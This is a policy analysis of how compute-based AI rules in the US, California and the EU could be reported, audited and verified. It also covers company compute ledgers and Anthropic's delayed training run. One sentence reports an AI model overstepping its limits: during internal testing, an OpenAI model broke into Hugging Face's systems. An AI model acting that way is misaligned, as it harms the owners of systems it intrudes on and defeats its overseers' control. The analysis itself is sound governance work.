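In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring American companies to email it each quarter if they were carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, acquiring a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, or planning to do either within six months (Federal Register, 2024). For example, a notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have thirty days to answer.

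This was advance notification, and six months' warning should be enough for most runs of this size because they need a lot of preparation. But a company that decided suddenly to train a model could still have finished before it had to report the run. Suppose it sent its notice on 15 April, decided on 20 April to train a new model and began on 25 April. A cluster at the reporting threshold could finish the run by 24 May, but the next notice would not be due until 15 July.

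The bureau counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, but it applied the threshold to each run and gave no rule for adding runs together. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning could have treated them as two runs, neither reportable. In its definition of a cluster, the bureau dropped the order's condition that the chips be in a single data centre, which could have brought in several linked buildings that the order left out. It also raised the minimum connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

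The draft rule used compute mainly to decide who had to report. It listed four topics for the bureau's questions: training activities and their security, ownership and protection of the parameters, safety tests, and other matters of safety or national security. The amount of compute used was not among them, though the bureau could have asked about it. The bureau could also have checked the answers, because the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind the rule, allows the government to inspect records and premises and to take sworn testimony. The draft rule set deadlines for correcting incomplete answers but included no procedure for checking whether answers were true.

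The reporting burden would have been small. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15 respondents, each would spend about 330 hours, or eight weeks of one employee's time. A treaty threshold of 10²² FLOP would impose that burden on many more companies.

### What Commerce collected before the order ended

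By then, Commerce had already gathered some information through a mandatory survey, sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024) presented the new duty as a source of advance warning about future breakthroughs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later described the survey as a pilot. Major developers and compute providers responded to it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

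The survey responses are confidential, and the Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish them unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The official accounts of the survey name no company or model and give no compute figure. When the bureau wrote in its draft rule that the threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", it cited the public dataset by Rahman, Owen and You rather than its own survey. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether companies calculated their compute in the same way, whether any company left out a run, or whether officials checked any of the figures.

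President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it and before Commerce issued a final rule. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct. A later president could still use the 1950 law to restart the reports. But other states would have little reason to rely on American reports that a new president can cancel, so a treaty would need a firmer basis in national law.

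The federal government's later approach uses tests of cyber capability instead of compute. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyber operations, after which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to thirty days before they release it to other trusted partners. The section on these models rules out its use as authority for compulsory licensing.

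This is closer to the capability-based limit that Scher and colleagues say they would prefer. But officials can test only a model that already exists, at least in part. The order does not require notice of planned runs or reports on clusters, so it gives the government none of the information that a compute cap would need.

### California's threshold

California brought the 10²⁶ threshold back in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53, a law on the transparency of frontier AI. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. The developer in the example above would have a frontier model under this definition, because its 9 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ operations add up to 1.1 ×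 10²⁶.

The law also avoids burdening small companies that adapt large models, because a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on the model. Tarnfield would not become a frontier developer by fine-tuning someone else's frontier model on 300 of its 2,000 chips.

A frontier developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report must include the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. None of these documents has to include the compute used to train a model, so readers cannot confirm that a company is right to treat a model as below the threshold.

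Anthropic's chief science officer has said that most of the company's 2026 Claude models fall below the compute threshold in the California law. If that count includes post-training, those models are not frontier models under the law. The only public evidence for this is the company's own statement.

Legislators seem to have anticipated the problem. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer. A compute cap has to meet both tests, so the first review will be worth reading for treaty drafters.

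### The EU's presumption and notification deadline

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used a cumulative total of more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider, meaning the company that places the model on the EU market, must report. This duty applies whether or not the company is based in Europe (Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

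Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. In its answers to common questions, the Commission describes this as a duty to notify when providers know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, so notice should usually arrive before or during training. But at 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, so a provider that decided on a run and started at once could finish it within the two weeks.

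The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For a model caught by the presumption, this would normally mean an estimate of its compute. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model once it becomes aware of it.

Outside estimates of how many models exceed the compute threshold might not reliably show whether notifications are missing. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that Epoch AI counted 12 notable models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2026, whereas MIRI had estimated about 30 for 2025. The two counts may differ in which models they include and how they treat uncertain estimates. Bertuzzi reported in the same month that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

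Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. Outsiders could use such a list to look for missing models but not to check compute figures, because the Commission has to publish only the list of models. A model could also be on the list for reasons other than compute.

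#### Models that nobody has released

A more serious gap concerns models that companies train but do not release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article by a Chinese legal commentator, notes that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. During internal testing in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The article argues that whether the Act's duties applied to that model is open to interpretation.

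The Commission's position that providers must notify during development narrows this gap for models they intend to sell, but it does less for a model that a company plans to keep for its own use. Under a compute cap, such a model would be just as illegal as a public one, so the duty to report has to begin with the training run rather than the release, as it already does in the draft treaties.

### The EU's documentation duty

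The AI Act also requires developers to document the compute used to train models far below 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation and give it to the Commission on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

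Tarnfield's planned model, at 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP, would exceed the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses as its main sign of a general-purpose model. If Tarnfield offered it in the EU, the company would have to record how much compute the finished run used. Neither version of MIRI's draft treaty requires this final figure. The training time would help an inspector check the compute figure, but the energy figure might not, because a provider that does not know how much energy it used may estimate it from the compute. The two figures would then agree even if both were wrong.

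### Powers to check the figure

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documentation, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena (2026) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

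*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission evaluates AI models. The Commission may ask for access to the model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, at the same level the provider's own employees have. It may appoint independent experts and require the provider to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. A provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission decides on a fine.

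These powers were designed for examining what a model can do, and they would confirm only part of a compute figure. An evaluator could count the 20 billion parameters in Tarnfield's model, but the standard formula also requires the number of training tokens. If Tarnfield claimed 2.15 trillion tokens instead of 4.3 trillion, it would halve its reported compute without changing the parameter count. To find the error, the Commission would need training logs or chip records. It could request these documents, but Tarnfield would have produced them itself. The regulation does not provide for sensors on the training cluster or for re-running the work.

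Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, which might help with this problem. Martino Lena welcomes the access but warns that providers still largely decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. This objection applies less to compute because the Commission has published its own method for counting it, although the provider still applies that method to records that only it can see.

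### The EU's enforcement record so far

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that time the AI Office received information from providers and talked with them about compliance, and most of the relevant providers signed a voluntary code of practice. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that, according to an official, some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information.

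The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its new powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, received requests, but that the Commission has not published the full list.

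The Commission is not known to have accepted, corrected or rejected a provider's compute figure in any public finding. The public record also does not show how many providers notified on time or how accurate their estimates were. The absence of a known violation is weak evidence of compliance, because the Commission has had its powers for only four months and most of what providers send it is confidential.

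The same law also requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, which lets outsiders check compliance. By 7 August 2026, researchers had found 39 summaries and thought that another 20, about a third of the expected total, were missing, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Providers may well have done better with their compute notifications, which concern fewer models, but nobody outside the Commission can count how many of those are missing.

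Staffing may also limit what the Commission can check. The AI Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Reviewing every published model between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under a treaty could take 33 to 62 full-time reviewers, on the lowest estimate given earlier. The EU's safety unit is about that size, although the EU's notification threshold is a thousand times higher than 10²² FLOP.

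### Rules that a treaty could reuse

The table compares the rules that used a compute threshold. Only the last three are in force.

| Rule | Who reports | Before or after training | Per run or per cluster | Who can check the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, owners of large clusters | Both | Per model and per cluster | Commerce had legal powers to inspect, but any use of them is not public |
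| Commerce proposal (never final) | The same | Up to six months before, then quarterly | Per run and per cluster | As above, with no set procedure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | After, by the time of release | Per model | Nobody routinely, because reports need not contain a figure |
| EU notification | Providers above 10²⁵ FLOP | Usually before or during | Per model | The Commission, mostly from the provider's own records |
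| EU documentation | Providers of general-purpose models | Final figure after | Per model | The same, on request |

Under all of these rules, developers decide for themselves whether they have crossed the threshold. A developer that wrongly concludes it has not will file nothing, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from one with nothing to report. The Commerce proposal would have partly remedied this by requiring a company that had reported once to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had no further runs or clusters to declare. A treaty could require such statements from every cluster for as long as it stayed registered, so that nobody could hide a run just by not filing.

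Neither the American order nor the EU's AI Act linked reports on training runs to reports on clusters. The American rules covered both, but the listed contents of a report did not include the cluster on which a developer would train. The EU rules apply to the model and include no register of clusters. An official with both an American cluster report and a European compute figure could have compared them, but no law provided for exchanging them. A treaty form would need to include the cluster's register number, the number of chips and the dates of the run.

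The thresholds aged quickly. In September 2024 the Commerce Department believed that nearly every model in use had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but by early 2026 the largest runs had probably passed that number. When a reporting threshold becomes outdated in this way, more companies have to report and the paperwork grows. An outdated cap would either block work that had come to seem ordinary or, as training methods improved, permit models its drafters meant to prevent.

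## Company compute ledgers and how they would be audited

None of these American or European rules makes a company account for everything its chips do. In November 2026 Dean and Larsen proposed that AI companies keep and publish such an account, which they call a verified compute allocation disclosure. They want companies to slow AI development by moving compute from research to other uses, such as serving customers, and an audited ledger would let a company prove that it had done so. Companies would follow the plan voluntarily or under national law. It would limit the share of compute that goes into research but would not limit any single training run.

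### One entry for every job

A company would keep a database with an entry for each job on its chips. Every entry would list the job's GPU-hours, chip type and time window, and the other fields would depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | User | Other details | Links to other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
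| Serving customers | Customer's key or login | Model, number of tokens, transcript, whether the text feeds into training | None |
| Internal use of models | Internal key | The same | Research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, number of tokens, transcript | Jobs it monitors |

Some customers have agreements under which the company keeps none of their text, so the ledger entries for their work would have no transcript. Links between entries let an auditor follow a chain in which an employee starts an AI agent, the agent launches an experiment, and the experiment starts further jobs.

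A research entry leaves out two things that are important for a compute cap, the FLOP used and the model that the job trained. The links show which job launched another, but not whether the second job continued training the first job's model. A treaty that added up compute along a model's line of descent would need fields for the starting model and the finished one.

One of Dean and Larsen's sample entries is a training job of 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, or about 218,000 H100-hours at the ratio implied by Marin's hardware. The job would use 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, or 7.8 × 10²³ with 8-bit numbers at 50%. Both totals are below the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, but an inspector could not tell from the entry which was right.

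### Sorting the work

The company next converts its different chips into one unit and sorts the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. The main division is between capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, as anything that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety. This includes training, experiments, data preparation and the internal use of models for any of these. Reinforcement learning rollouts would therefore count as capabilities work when they help train a more capable model, although the company first logs them as inference.

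Dean and Larsen give two examples of the result. The second shows the same company after it has slowed its research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the text later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
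| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They add the first two rows together, so capabilities work falls from 66% of the total to 20%.

Tarnfield uses 25% of its chips for its new model, 60% for its chatbot and 15% for fine-tuning for clients. Fine-tuning is a service to customers, but it also makes a model better at something. The company could therefore report either 25% or 40% of its computing as capabilities work, depending on the definition, without misstating any chip-hours. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot substantially improve its models with work that falls outside it.

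AI Futures Project, which published Dean and Larsen's proposal, had earlier suggested a way to avoid this judgement for safety research in *How to pace the US frontier*. A company would have to devote a minimum share of its compute, perhaps 25%, to safety research and publish the code and results. If it did capabilities research under that heading, it would have to publish discoveries that its competitors could use. However, a company might keep its best models and methods out of the safety work to avoid exposing them, which would make the research less useful.

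### What the public and the auditor would see

Dean and Larsen suggest a public disclosure every two weeks. It would contain the shares, the methods used to estimate and audit them, the ratios between chips, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute had gone into improving capabilities, the chance of drawing at least one such project would be 96%, though someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

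A false report should carry a penalty. Dean and Larsen would first have companies include the figures in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53, then move them into financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible. They expect legal liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully, though it would not rule out deception by executives or a conspiracy hidden from the leadership.

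Investors already receive a rough version of this account. Anthropic's IPO filing breaks down its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. The figures have legal weight, but they are six-month totals in dollars, so they cannot show what any group of chips was doing in a particular week.

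An auditor would have two tasks, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. The first is to check that the compute the auditor can see was used as the company claims, and the second is to make sure that the company has no other compute that the auditor can't see. Sampling and re-running jobs would help with the first task, which resembles checking a set of accounts. The second requires an inventory that includes chips the company rents from others.

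Auditors would also need an agreed standard for counting compute. In early 2025, the only openly available guidelines came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025). The paper proposes counting all the compute used on a project. The European Commission's later method applies to individual models, not to all of a company's work.

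Opinions differ on whether such an audit is already possible. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists how compute is divided between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify immediately or in the near future, but cautions that audits by people require some access and trust. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in the same year that it would take about five years of work to be able to verify rules on data-centre computing. The two views are easier to reconcile if the first is about a cooperative company and the second is about a rival state.

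#### A review at Anthropic

No frontier company is known to have had a ledger like this audited by outsiders. The closest thing to a trial is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training compute, staff numbers, benchmark results and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

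METR's review shows that a company will open sensitive records to outsiders, but that little of what they find may reach the public. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own conclusions depended on the redacted material. An auditor of compute ledgers would need at least that right, and a foreign government might not accept redactions at all.

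Keeping pace would also be difficult. Fitting eleven weeks of work by two and a half people into each two-week period would take about 14 people per company. An audit of routine records should need less effort than a first investigation, particularly once software does much of the matching, but nobody has measured how much less.

### A 6% error and a cap on each run

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. This estimate assumes that companies and auditors adopt those measures and that the measures work as intended. The system does not yet exist, and Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal, which they published quickly because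 they consider the matter urgent.

An error of 6% of all compute would be acceptable for the ledger's main purpose, because capabilities work falls by 46 percentage points between the two examples and an auditor would be unlikely to confuse them. Tighter limits are harder to check. Under the 15% cap on capabilities research that Dean and Larsen suggest, a company that reported exactly 15% might really be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. Smaller categories are even harder to check. In the first example, all research outside capabilities takes 4% of compute, which is less than the error.

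A limit on each training run is much more demanding. The next table compares 6% of a cluster's chip-hours over two weeks with the 280,000 H100-hours that an 8-bit run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs at 50% utilisation.

| H100s | 6% of two weeks, in chip-hours | Equivalent in runs of 10²⁴ FLOP | Error that would be as large as one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (Tarnfield) | 40,000 | 0.14 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 0.7 | 8.4% |
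| 100,000 | 2 million | 7 | 0.8% |
| 300,000 | 6 million | 22 | 0.3% |

On a cluster of 100,000 chips, the ledger could therefore be as accurate as Dean and Larsen hope and still miss seven prohibited runs in two weeks, or about three if the runs used 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. On clusters of fewer than about 14,000 chips, one period's error is too small to hide a whole prohibited run, but errors can add up over several periods. If Tarnfield concealed 6% of its chip-hours in every period, it could complete a run at the cap in 14 weeks. One period's error would be enough for 14 runs at the monitored threshold of 10²² FLOP.

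The comparison is less favourable for a ledger, because it covers all of a company's clusters together. Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026 averages about $685 million every two weeks. Six percent of that is $41 million, about forty times MIRI's estimate of the cost of a run at the cap.

These figures show how large a run could fit within the error, but an auditor might still find one. Much of the 6% could be hundreds of small jobs that are hard to classify, each too small to hide a large training run. A run at the cap also keeps many chips busy on one task, so it should be easier to spot in the job log than its share of the total suggests.

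A more basic problem is that even accurate published shares do not separate one large run from thousands of experiments. Capabilities research is a permitted category, and at 64% of a 100,000-chip cluster it uses 21.5 million chip-hours in two weeks, enough for 77 runs at the cap. A company could report that share accurately and still break the treaty many times. An inspector enforcing a cap would need the individual entries, with every job above the monitored threshold listed by FLOP, starting model and approval number. The shares would be useful mainly for checking that the list left out no large block of chip-hours.

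### Research that continues while training waits

Lifland, who works with Larsen at the AI Futures Project, argues that nearly every restriction on AI development short of switching off the chips requires accounts of compute. A government that required approval before training would have to know that no training was happening on chips it could not see. A rule against using new models for research would require records of which models a company's staff were running. Even a safety rule, such as compulsory monitoring of AI agents, would fail if the company could turn off the monitoring on some of its hardware. Lifland has medium confidence in this argument.

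The argument is convincing for rules about how a company uses its chips, but weaker for physical limits. For example, Clymer's proposal to slow the connections between racks would obstruct large-scale training even if inspectors had only a partial record of the work. But slow connections would do little to restrict experiments that fit inside one rack, and those experiments matter to Lifland's second point.

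If a rule only delays training runs, researchers can keep finding better methods. Lifland calls the unused improvements a "software overhang". When training resumes, the developer applies all of them at once and progress jumps. At the rates of progress described earlier, a year of unused improvements would have the same effect as three to ten times as much compute. Rivals could also steal the improvements before anyone had used them.

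The research ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues would limit such a build-up. A ledger could help inspectors enforce the ban by recording experiments, including those that AI agents launch without a researcher requesting each one. But an auditor would have to judge what each experiment was for, and the 6% estimate includes uncertainty about such judgements only if the extra auditing measures work.

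### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the security of the model's parameters and its alignment, meaning how well it behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the decision, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

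A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell a deliberate pause from a normal gap between runs, since Anthropic might have just finished pre-training and already planned to spend those weeks on post-training. Another commenter thought an employee would expose a false claim. That is plausible for a lie but less so for an exaggeration, because employees may disagree about when the run would otherwise have begun.

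An outsider would need records of both the plan and the work.

| Point to establish | Useful records | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had meant to start in November | Schedules and chip reservations from before the decision | Large projects often slip for ordinary reasons |
| No pre-training of the model took place before January | Job logs for all owned and rented chips, matched with suppliers' records | Someone must decide when a large experiment becomes the run itself |
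| The January run began with untrained parameters | The starting seed and the first checkpoints | An outsider would need access to confidential files |
| The reserved chips did something else meanwhile | Entries for those chips from November to January | Other capabilities research could have taken their place |

Three of Dean and Larsen's two-week disclosures would cover the six weeks, but they might show nothing unusual, because the capabilities share would stay at 64% if the chips set aside for pre-training ran experiments instead. The delay in the first row of the table is the hardest claim to verify, because that requires knowing what would have happened without it. A company that wanted others to believe a future delay could file its training schedule with an auditor in advance, or publish a hash of it.

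Outside evaluators could already do part of this auditing. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees. METR's review cannot confirm the delay in pre-training Anthropic's next model, because it ended in October. Evaluators who were present from November to January could check the job logs and report publicly that they found no such pre-training, without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

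Confirming the six-week delay would not show that it slowed AI development by six weeks. Lifland (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the postponement. At threefold to tenfold progress a year, six weeks of better methods would be worth 14–30% more compute in the January run. This supports the direction of the estimate but not its exact size.

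Amodei's second promise would be easier to check with a ledger. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. In Dean and Larsen's ledger, each entry for internal use names the model and links to any research jobs it launched. An auditor who also knew when training ended could search for research jobs that the new model had launched within those 14 days. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to this wait throughout the coming years of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

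### Objections and company responses

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, AI policy writer Leicht (2026) doubts that limits on compute would hold. Leicht writes that such limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they seem fairly easy to game. Leicht would combine them with safety standards that a developer must meet before continuing, and with limits on how fast capabilities may grow. Dean and Larsen largely share the doubt about unaudited figures, so they want the additional measures. They and Leicht disagree about whether auditing can keep up with companies that have billions of dollars at stake, which no trial has yet tested.

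Other critics propose different restrictions. Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers limits on companies' internal use of new models. elifland and romeo (2026) reply in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that a cap on research compute is about as good as a delay on internal use, or slightly better, and that they would ideally have both. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes moving compute away from automated AI research only if that research crosses a risk threshold. Each of these rules would still require some record of what the company's chips had been used for.

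Capabilities research may not have to shrink, according to one economic model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking extra compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving a large amount of compute from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance to 51%. The best rule that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. The result depends on the assumed productivity of safety research. If the extra compute came only from customers, auditors would have to verify a rise in safety work instead of a large fall in capabilities work. Safety work is the smaller category and the one with the least certain boundary.

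Companies have shown some interest in reallocation but have made few commitments. According to Leicht, Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to inference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October filing as accepting embedded evaluators but treating further slowing as something the whole industry would have to do together. About a month later, Anthropic announced its delay without waiting for other companies. Audited ledgers would be most valuable to a company in that position, which could use them to show competitors that it had slowed down and to check whether they had done the same.
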